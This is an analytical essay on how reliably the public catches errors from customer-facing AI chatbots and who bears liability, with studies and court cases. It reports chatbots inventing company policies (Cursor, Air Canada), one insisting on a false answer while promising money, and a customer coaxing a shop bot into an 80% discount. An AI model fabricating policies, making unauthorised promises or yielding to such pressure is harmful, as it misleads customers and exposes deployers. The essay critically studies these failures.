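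A direct test of the second premise would give the same wrong answers to lay people and professionals, and neither experiment did this. Two other studies come closer, because lay people and professionals rated the same AI systems. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three AI models' answers to patients' questions, while ten lay readers rated all three favourably and similarly. Lay readers tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

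The second study was much larger. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) assigned 802 US adults to either a plain chatbot or an agent that led them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Both used the same model. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of sessions with the agent, compared with 50.6% with the chatbot, and 73.8% of patients who used the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the chatbot. However, clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same session were not significantly correlated.

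The two groups in that study answered different questions, and patients are the best judges of whether they feel prepared. Still, a deployer that relies on satisfaction scores to find bad answers will probably miss many of them.

Evidence from law and finance is thinner but points the same way. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on an AI model's advice than on a lawyer's. The AI's text was harder to read, and people may have preferred it because they took complexity for quality. The AI's advice may also have been good, so preferring it was not necessarily a mistake.

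*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that participants made better investment decisions with an AI adviser that took account of their preferences, but couldn't tell it from one that did not. Participants also trusted an adviser given an extroverted personality more than one given a conscientious personality, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice.

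### Confident wording and warnings

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that fluent and confident language makes an AI's errors hard to detect, because its fabrications have the same style as its facts. One of the Oxford participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A deployer might therefore hope to make readers more careful by having the agent sound less sure.

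In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants generally found the chatbot confident even when its answer contained a "probably", and the accuracy of the advice mattered much more to their trust than its tone did. The survey did not vary tone and accuracy independently, so it can't rule out an effect of tone, but it suggests that a few hedging words are too weak a signal of uncertainty.

Most chatbots carry a general warning instead. The survey found no consistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion. Nearly nine in ten people were willing to seek one after some answers without a disclaimer, but only half were after one answer that had a disclaimer. How risky people thought the symptoms were probably mattered more, and the disclaimers also differed in wording.

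Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one-line notice. They assigned 500 US adults to see either the notice or a series of cards that each explained a risk and gave an example of a poor health answer. Some people also saw cards on why language models make such mistakes. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

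The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. Explaining the causes of the mistakes made no clear difference. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew more about AI were more confident after seeing the cards, and people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident.

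The warnings also worked better for some uses than others. People who saw the cards leaned further towards search engines for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but they still preferred the AI for emotional companionship.

Lower trust is useful only if people become warier of wrong answers in particular. A customer who trusts the airline's assistant less may disbelieve its correct statements too. Zhou and colleagues didn't test which of these happens, because nobody in their experiment had to accept or reject an answer. They do cite earlier experiments in which persistent disclaimers or highlighted expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance, but the effects varied with the task and the user. In the experiment with medical students, a standard notice made no difference. A disclaimer is a weak way to protect the reader, whatever its effect on the deployer's legal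 position. It would also be hard to get customers of a real product to read a series of cards before asking about a refund.

### What a lay reader lacks

Customers often have more time to check an AI's answer than a call-centre clerk does, and a much stronger motive, since their own money or health is at stake. They are also free to ignore the answer. They are at a disadvantage mostly because they know less. They lack expertise, cannot see internal records, have not used the agent often enough to learn its usual mistakes, and have no colleague to ask.

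Expertise is the most obvious advantage that staff have over the public. Even a clerk who only half remembers the fare rules has some reason to doubt an answer that promises a customer cash. In many deployments, access to internal records matters just as much. A clerk can open the booking and see which fare the customer bought, while a customer who doubts the assistant's answer may have only the airline's website to check it against. Customers know some things that the airline doesn't, such as what a member of staff told them at the gate, and patients know their own symptoms. But as the Oxford trial showed, they often don't know which of these facts matter.

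A clerk who reads dozens of an assistant's drafts a day may learn which kind of ticket it tends to get wrong. Most customers ask only once, so they can't learn this way, and they discover that an answer was wrong when, for example, an airline refuses them a refund. General experience with chatbots may partly make up for this, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* (Carl, Haggenmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that among 292 urology patients who tried a chatbot, those with previous experience were less likely to rate it above a urologist. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between experience and trust.

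A clerk who is unsure can also ask a colleague. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 78.3% of 115 patients and relatives had not discussed an AI's answers with a health professional, although most were at least moderately concerned about their accuracy. People can ask friends and family, but that sometimes makes things worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on borderline cases. It changed its recommendation in 13.3% of responses when they added that friends or family had played down the symptoms, and in 3.3% when they did not. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable.

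### Search engines and human staff

One objection to treating the public as a special case is that people have long dealt with unreliable information. They look up symptoms online, and they ask shop assistants and call-centre clerks who are sometimes wrong. They also don't seem especially credulous about AI. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, though the experiments mostly recorded intentions rather than behaviour.

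Human staff are fallible, but a competent clerk or doctor asks for missing facts, which a plain chatbot may not do. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that a well-designed agent can ask for them too. The objection is therefore stronger for an agent that interviews its users than for one that answers whatever they type.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented, inconsistent and hard for lay people to evaluate, and notes that search results can alarm people by giving prominence to severe but unlikely conditions. A chatbot turns this information into one coherent reply. Many people prefer that, and 53% of the urology patients thought the chatbot answered their questions better than search engines did. But a single reply can hide disagreements between websites that would have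 shown people the answer is uncertain.

The Oxford trial is the fairest test of the objection, because its control group mostly used search engines and familiar websites. That group understood their symptoms better than the AI users did, but chose the right course of action no more often. Only 43% of all the answers in the trial named the right action, so people did not do especially well without AI. An airline that replaces a confusing help page with an assistant may leave its customers no worse off, but if it replaces its clerks, it removes the people who asked about the cancelled flight and read the draft answer before the customer heard it.

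## What a missing check costs

How much protection customers lose when an airline removes its clerks depends on how many errors the clerks were catching. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

harm = N × e × (1 − d) × s

N is the number of outputs in a given period, e is the share that are wrong, d is the share of errors the reader detects, and s is the average harm from an undetected error. If the airline moves its assistant from the call centre to the website and nothing else changes, only d differs.

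### A worked example

Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and 1% of them are wrong. Each month, 1,000 wrong answers then reach a reader.

| Reader | Detection rate | Wrong answers that get through | Error rate at which a public-facing agent would let through as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert employee | 45% | 550 | 0.61% |
| Novice employee | 20% | 800 | 0.89% |
| Member of the public | 10% | 900 | 1% |

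The airline would have to eliminate nearly four in ten of the assistant's errors to make the website as safe as a call centre staffed by experts, but only one in nine to match one staffed by novices.

These inputs are illustrative. The rates for employees are roughly the shares of mammograms that very experienced and inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study graded correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The 10% for the public is an assumption based only on the fact that customers usually know less than staff, and it could be far too low. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey rejected 58% of inaccurate health answers when asked to judge them. At that rate, only 420 errors would get through, fewer than with the experts. The two studies used different kinds of error, so they can't show that lay people read more critically than radiologists.

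Detection also varies from task to task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both cases, so the false findings apparently didn't sway them.

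The benefit of a check rises steeply as readers get better at catching errors. Replacing the novices in the example with the public increases undetected errors by an eighth, and would increase them by only a quarter if the public caught nothing. But if the airline's clerks were as good as the advanced radiology residents, who chose the right next step in 89% of cases where the AI's estimate was wrong, about 110 errors would get through. Moving the agent to the website would then multiply that number by eight.

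### Severity, volume and redress

If an airline's call-centre clerks are bad at checking an AI agent's answers, their checks explain little of the difference in risk between the call centre and the website. Volume could easily matter more, since a website that answers ten times as many questions will produce ten times as many errors at the same error rate. Severity could also matter more, since a wrong answer about a refund might cost a customer several hundred dollars, compared with a small fee for a wrong answer about the size of a cabin bag.

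Redress, which means correcting a wrong output or compensating the person it harmed, lowers s. If the airline honoured four out of five of its assistant's wrong promises, customers would bear the loss from 180 errors a month instead of 900. Redress would shift the rest of the loss to the airline without removing it. It also can't undo a missed funeral or, in a hospital, an injury.

The reader can affect s as well as d. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 wrong answers would cost a customer $10 each and the other 100 would cost $500 each. A clerk who catches 45% of each kind misses errors that cost customers $32,450. A clerk who catches 90% of the $500 errors and 40% of the $10 errors also catches 45% overall, but the errors this clerk misses cost $10,400, less than a third as much. A deployer may therefore gain more by directing its staff's attention to answers where a mistake would be expensive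 than by asking them to read everything a little more carefully.

A check also causes problems when the assistant is right, and the formula leaves these out. At a 1% error rate, 99,000 answers a month are correct. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected 14% of accurate advice, and customers who did the same would reject about 13,900 correct answers a month, or 24 for every wrong one they rejected. Many would phone the airline to confirm, but some might buy a ticket they didn't need. The formula also leaves out customers who misunderstand a correct answer. Judging by the Oxford trial, this may be the larger problem.

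### Errors that repeat

Multiplying the number of answers by the error rate gives the expected number of errors, but not how alike they are. Suppose customers ask the assistant 100 different questions, each of them 1,000 times a month. It might answer each question wrongly one time in 100, or it might answer 99 questions correctly every time and one wrongly every time. Either way it gives 1,000 wrong answers a month, but in the second case, if the question it gets wrong is about cancelled flights, everyone who asks it is told the same false rule.

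Language models repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to models of various sizes. When a model answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Compared with smaller models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

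Those models are now old, and most did not reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of a newer open model, Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Across five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, the rate ranged from 19% to 77% with reasoning and from 10% to 65% without it. The highest rates came from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers, but reasoning increased the rate in all ten comparisons.

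Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems they got wrong more often than right fell by a factor of 2.7. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. Neither study tested customer-service agents, which also depend on documents the deployer supplies. If the airline leaves an outdated fare page in its assistant's files, the assistant will probably give many customers the same wrong answer, however good the model is.

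Customers have more trouble catching an error when the agent repeats it. The easiest way to check a doubtful answer is to ask again, but an agent making a self-consistent error will give the same wrong answer. Asking a different model works better. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one of the models they studied made self-consistent errors, and found that a model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But the other model would need the airline's rules, which a customer may not be able to give it.

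When an assistant in a call centre keeps making the same mistake about cancelled flights, a clerk who notices can tell the whole room, and colleagues will then catch an error they would otherwise have missed. Website customers don't hear from each other, so the thousandth is as likely to believe the false rule as the first. One correction by the airline would protect everyone who asks afterwards, so the number of customers misled depends largely on how soon the airline finds out.

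### How long an error goes unnoticed

If each misled customer independently has a 2% chance of complaining, the first complaint comes, on average, from the 50th misled customer (1/0.02). If employees report 30% of the wrong answers they receive, the first report comes at about the third error.

Some errors will last much longer than average. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 misled customers complains (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), while the chance that employees report none of the first ten errors is about 3%. The number of days an error lasts also depends on how often the question comes up. A false rule that misleads 30 customers a day reaches its 50th customer on the second day, but one that misleads one customer a day takes about seven weeks. Customers may also not discover the error until the airline refuses their claim, perhaps weeks after the conversation.

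Both reporting rates are assumptions, and evidence from other fields suggests that they could be far off. According to *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45% of cases. If 45% of misled customers complained to the airline, the first complaint would come, on average, from about the second customer misled. But the 45% includes complaints to banks and government agencies, which the seller might never see. Fraud victims who answer a survey also know that someone cheated them, while an airline customer may never learn that the assistant was wrong to say no refund was due.

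For employees, the nearest comparison is with hospitals. *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that incident reports and other surveillance systems together missed half of harm events. An earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reporting alone captured 14%. At those rates, the first report would come at about the second harm event with all the systems combined, or the seventh with incident reporting alone.

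The 30% figure is too high for the novices in the worked example, because they notice only 20% of the errors they read. If they report 30% of the errors they notice, they report 6% of all errors, and the first report comes at about the 17th error. By the same calculation, the experts' first report comes at about the seventh error. On these figures, the call centre finds out three to seven times sooner than the website, rather than 15 times sooner.

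Low complaint rates also limit redress. If the airline compensates only customers who complain, and 2% of them do, 98% get nothing, however generous the policy. To reach the others, the airline would have to search its chat records for everyone who received the same wrong answer and compensate them.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, lost customers within hours because of a false answer from its support bot. Cursor had begun logging some users out when they switched between computers. In a thread on the company's forum called *Auto logout frequently*, one user wrote that the problem had started about a week earlier.

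Another user asked customer support about the logouts. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" replied by email, calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes the email as saying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and the company had no such policy.

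The user posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News, and other customers replied that they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, a Cursor representative wrote in the Reddit thread that customers were free to use several machines, and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". The company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that had caused the logouts. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised. According to eWeek, the company now labels support replies written by AI.

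Goldman and Fisher each describe a single email, and neither reports how many other customers received the same answer. Most of the damage seems to have come from people who read about the policy online and had never asked the bot. The formula can represent this only as one error with a very large s. An airline that estimated s from its ordinary mistakes would leave out the rare mistake that spreads widely online.

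The customers were programmers, presumably better than most people at spotting a software fault. But they couldn't look up the company's internal policies, and the false rule explained why they were being logged out. PYMNTS writes in *Courts to Companies* (2026) that an invented policy that arrives through a company's own support channel "looks like the real thing".

An employee might not have caught the error either. In the forum thread, someone apparently from the company told users they could indeed use Cursor on only "one machine at a time", but blamed the logouts on side effects of recent changes and promised a fix within 24 hours. The thread is undated, so this reply may have come before or after Sam's email. A support worker who had read only the first half of the reply might have approved Sam's answer, though one who knew about the fault would probably have stopped it.

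The problem was also discovered quickly, in three hours, partly because the angry customers use public forums for work. An airline passenger who gets a wrong answer about a voucher is less likely to start a thread that thousands of people read.

Anysphere kept using AI for support, including inside the company. Nolan reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk* (December 2025) that, according to Truell, the help desk was handling 80% of employees' support tickets. If it invents a login rule, the employee who asked can check directly with the engineers who run the login system.

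## Who answers for what a chatbot tells a customer

When a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer and the customer loses money, somebody has to bear the loss. In common-law countries such as Canada and England, the customer's most natural claim is for negligent misrepresentation, the legal wrong of carelessly making a false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses by it. In Canada, the customer must prove five things:

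1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer suffered a loss as a result.

An airline whose website assistant promises a cash refund on a voucher-only ticket would probably lose on the first two points, because it owes its customers a duty of care and the promise is false. It was careless if, for example, it had left an outdated fare page in the assistant's files. The loss can be harder to prove. A customer who bought a replacement ticket because of the promise has a claim, but one who would have bought the same ticket anyway has lost nothing by believing it.

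The fourth element is reasonable reliance, which means the customer was entitled to act on the statement without checking it further. If a court expects customers to look up the fare rules themselves, those who didn't will bear the loss; otherwise the airline will bear it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, but the policy on that page allowed no reductions after the trip.

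Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, later booked one back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on the first day, and an employee had said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee explained when to apply. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

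Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

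The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. People normally check a doubtful answer against a more reliable source, but Moffatt would have been comparing two statements by the same company, with no way of knowing which one it would honour. Still, a customer who noticed the contradiction would have had good reason to phone and ask.

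Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal therefore rejected the contract defence for lack of evidence and did not decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected the airline.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, because two of its sums are wrong by C$10 each.) Moffatt ended up roughly where they would have been if Air Canada had honoured what the chatbot had told them, but 15 months later and with the help of a screenshot of the chat.

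Courts elsewhere need not follow a small-claims ruling, and Air Canada's defence in this one was weak. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have displayed a sentence that somebody at the airline had written. If so, the airline's carelessness is easy to see. But if a language model makes up a rule that appears nowhere in its files, the company can argue that the mistake happened despite reasonable care.

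### The clinic with two specialists

A German court considered an argument of that kind in May 2026. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are practising doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked about their qualifications, the chatbot on the company's website called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine", then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed specialist training, and the second and third specialist titles do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued to stop the claims and has published the judgment.

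Aesthetify said that an outside supplier had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no such error, and that the chatbot worked autonomously. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still attributed the answers to the company. As the law firm Härting explains in *A chatbot gone astray*, the decisive reason was that the company clearly could influence the system enough. After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally on the subject and had a filter added to block the German word for a medical specialist. The court thought the company could have done this before launch, because prospective patients would obviously ask about the subject.

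The association sued under unfair competition law, which does not require it to prove carelessness or find a patient who lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, but awarded no compensation to patients. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final.

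DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment may be the start of a trend in which courts effectively hold companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for what chatbots on their own websites tell consumers. Two rulings don't establish such a trend, especially since the German claim did not depend on fault and the airline in the Canadian case offered almost no evidence that it had taken care. DLA Piper also knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026.

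The excuse that the chatbot acted by itself looks weak. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that the claimant was partly at fault. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) for businesses whose agents deal with queries or refunds. The law firm Knights, in *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*, quotes the CMA's view that a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's. Breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of global turnover.

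### Readers who could check, and readers who did

Aesthetify's second defence was that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, where the information was correct. The Hamm court disagreed, saying that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

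The court gave no evidence for its view of consumers, and participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey were more sceptical than that view implies. But someone asking a clinic's own chatbot about the clinic's doctors has less reason to be suspicious than someone rating answers for a researcher.

Google used a similar defence in Munich over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and connected two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word for "scam". The system had confused the publishers with dubious firms, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

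Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. In its judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is normally still liable for a statement that further research could disprove. The court borrowed a press law rule about the "front-page reader", as the trade publication PPC Land translates the term, who sees the headline and never opens the paper. Under this rule, a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, and the court treated the overview the same way. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

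The Munich court granted only an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl knew that ChatGPT tends to invent things and had seen several warnings. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his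 position would not have taken it as fact without trying to verify it.

Walters lost for two other reasons, either of which would have been enough. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damage. The court rejected his argument that it was negligent to release a model known to make things up, because that standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, whatever care it took.

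The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the provider of a general-purpose chat app in December 2025. According to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), published by CTILS, a user called Liang asked the app about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the app insisted it was right. It then promised him RMB 100,000 if it was wrong and suggested he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for RMB 9,999.

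The court held that the promise did not bind the provider. An AI system has no legal capacity to make a promise, the provider had not used the app to make one on its behalf, and Liang could not reasonably treat such uncertain output as a commitment. As for the false information, the provider had posted conspicuous warnings and taken the usual technical steps to improve accuracy, and the court found that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed. The court said that apps for health care or psychological counselling would have to meet a higher standard.

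| Case | Speaker | Reader | Warning | Reliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, British Columbia | Air Canada's own chatbot | A customer about to buy tickets | None mentioned in the decision | Reasonable, with no duty to compare two pages | Customer won C$812.02 |
| Munich | Google's AI Overviews | Anyone searching for the publishers | AI label and links, but no sign in the text that it might be unreliable | Users had no reason to check | Publishers won an interim injunction |
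| *Walters*, Georgia | ChatGPT | A journalist familiar with its errors | Repeated warnings | The reader disbelieved the answer | OpenAI won |
| Hangzhou | A general-purpose chat app | A user who disputed the false answer | On the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface | Not reasonable to rely on the promised payment | Provider won |

In both cases that the AI company won, the reader had already recognised the error. Neither court had to decide what the company would owe someone who saw the same warnings, believed the answer anyway and lost money.

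The warnings can't explain all the differences in the results, because the four claims also differed in kind. Moffatt and Liang sued over statements made to them, while Walters and the German publishers sued over what an AI system had told other people about them. The other three wanted money, but the publishers wanted the statements stopped, and German law doesn't require fault for that.

### A company's own bot and a general assistant

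An airline knows its own fare rules better than anyone else and decides whether to honour them, so a customer who asks its website assistant about refunds has gone to the best available source. The company that runs a general assistant has no such authority over a university's campuses or a lawsuit in another state, and its users can look for a better source.

The airline can also predict that its customers will mostly ask about bookings, bags and refunds, so it can test those answers before launch. The Hamm court expected Aesthetify to have done the same for questions about its doctors. In the Hangzhou case, people could ask about anything, so the court thought it unrealistic to expect the provider to verify every answer.

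English law seems likely to draw a similar line. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce considers liability for a false statement more likely where a company presents a chatbot as speaking for it, adopts the chatbot's output, or publishes that output without adequate oversight. The taskforce's statement is not law, but English judges have adopted some of its earlier statements, as Legal IT Insider notes in *AI liability clarified?*. The taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee.

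A customer misled by an airline's chatbot would normally sue the airline rather than the developer of the underlying model. The airline may be able to recover some of the cost. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* explains that an organisation with a duty it can't delegate remains liable to the person harmed, but can seek a contribution from the tool's developer unless their contract prevents it.

Operators of general assistants can also be held liable. In September 2025, a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, responsible for a false statement that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the same principle in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, although the courts applied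 different laws. This reading may be slightly optimistic, since the Frankfurt claimant lost because the AI summary was not false, and the Hamm and Munich judgments were not final.

In Hamburg, as in Munich, the claimant was not part of the conversation. A warning on the screen may make the user more cautious, but it doesn't protect an association or a publisher that never sees the screen and can't correct the answer before others read it. American defamation law treats such warnings differently, at least on the reasoning in *Walters*, because a statement doesn't damage anyone's reputation if the reader doesn't believe it.

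Product liability law could make some of these questions about care irrelevant, because it usually requires no proof of negligence. The Hangzhou court refused to apply it, reasoning that generative AI is a service with no stable quality standard to inspect it against. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses, so it could matter a good deal to a patient whom a health chatbot harms but hardly at all to an airline passenger who overpays for a ticket. The UK's older rules on defective products are similarly limited to physical harm in this context, according to Pinsent Masons, and it is unclear how they apply to IT systems.

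### How far a disclaimer protects the company

The warnings in *Walters* and the Hangzhou case helped the providers, but both courts also considered what the companies had done to reduce errors. OpenAI's expert described its efforts as industry-leading, and Walters did not contest this. The Chinese provider had passed the required security assessments and showed that it used several layers of safeguards. Neither ruling suggests that a company can release a carelessly made product and meet its duty to users with a warning alone.

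Disclaimers may also become less useful to companies as AI improves, because the more often an assistant is right, the less reasonable it is to expect people to assume each answer is probably made up. A year after *Walters*, the media-law blog Inforrm asked whether courts would keep giving warnings so much weight once people trusted AI in their everyday and professional decisions.

A general warning that a company's own service bot can make mistakes also doesn't tell customers which answers are wrong. Customers ask the airline's assistant about refunds because they want to know the airline's rule. *Chatbots duty of care*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, draws a comparison with someone who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, and argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer reduced that person's duty to nothing. It would be just as odd, the article adds, if everything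 a chatbot told people about its own role enlarged the provider's duty.

A more specific notice might work better. Air Canada could not explain why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot. If the chatbot had stated beside its answer that the linked page contained the binding rule and overrode the chat, Moffatt would have known which to believe. None of these rulings addresses such a notice, and a court might still think it unfair to offer a chatbot for quick answers and then make customers look up every one. Shoosmiths advises UK organisations to tell users that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be inaccurate, and that its views are not the organisation's own. That last statement may be hard to reconcile with a bot that carries the airline's logo and processes its refunds.

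The customer's expertise may affect how much the company pays. English courts can reduce damages when claimants are partly to blame for their own loss. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the taskforce's view that courts are less likely to blame a non-commercial user of AI than a commercial one. A multinational with its own tax department might therefore recover less than a café owner's customer who believed the same wrong answer.

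The experiment with the standard notice suggests that a disclaimer may leave just as many people misled even if it works in court. If courts accepted that notice as a defence, the airline's customers would bear the cost of its false promises, and the airline would have less reason to fix the assistant. Laws that require a company to disclose that a chatbot is an AI don't solve this, because customers who know that an answer came from an AI may still not know whether it is right.

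### The 80% discount

If a customer wants the company to keep a chatbot's promise rather than pay for the loss it caused, the claim will probably depend on apparent authority. Under this rule, an agent's acts bind the principal if the principal led others to believe the agent was authorised to perform them. If a shop puts someone behind the till, for example, customers can assume that person may sell goods at the marked price, even if the owner has privately forbidden it.

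A dispute in Britain in early 2026 shows how far customers might go to hold a business to its chatbot's offers. The only account comes from the owner of a small business, who asked for legal advice on Reddit. The shop's chatbot was meant to help people navigate the website, and it could also register orders and collect contact details. One customer got it to offer a 25% discount and then, as the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports, raised this to 80%. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* adds that this reportedly took an hour and that the chatbot then produced a discount code. The shop's system rejected the code, but the customer typed it into the comments on an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit, and threatened to sue when the owner cancelled. The owner refunded the deposit, and no court decided the dispute.

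Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to what their service chatbots promise. Businesses choose the chatbot, set its limits and put their name on it, while customers can't tell whether a promise is authorised. That is a good argument for holding a business to an ordinary promise, such as a refund within 90 days.

The argument for apparent authority is much weaker here. The belief that an agent has authority must come from something the principal did, and a chatbot can't create its own authority by offering larger and larger discounts. The shop had offered help with the website, not negotiation. Few people would believe that a shop had authorised 80% off because someone had kept asking for an hour, and the rejected code was another clear sign that it hadn't. If the chatbot had offered 25% off in reply to a simple question, and the checkout had accepted the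 code, the owner would have been in a more difficult position.

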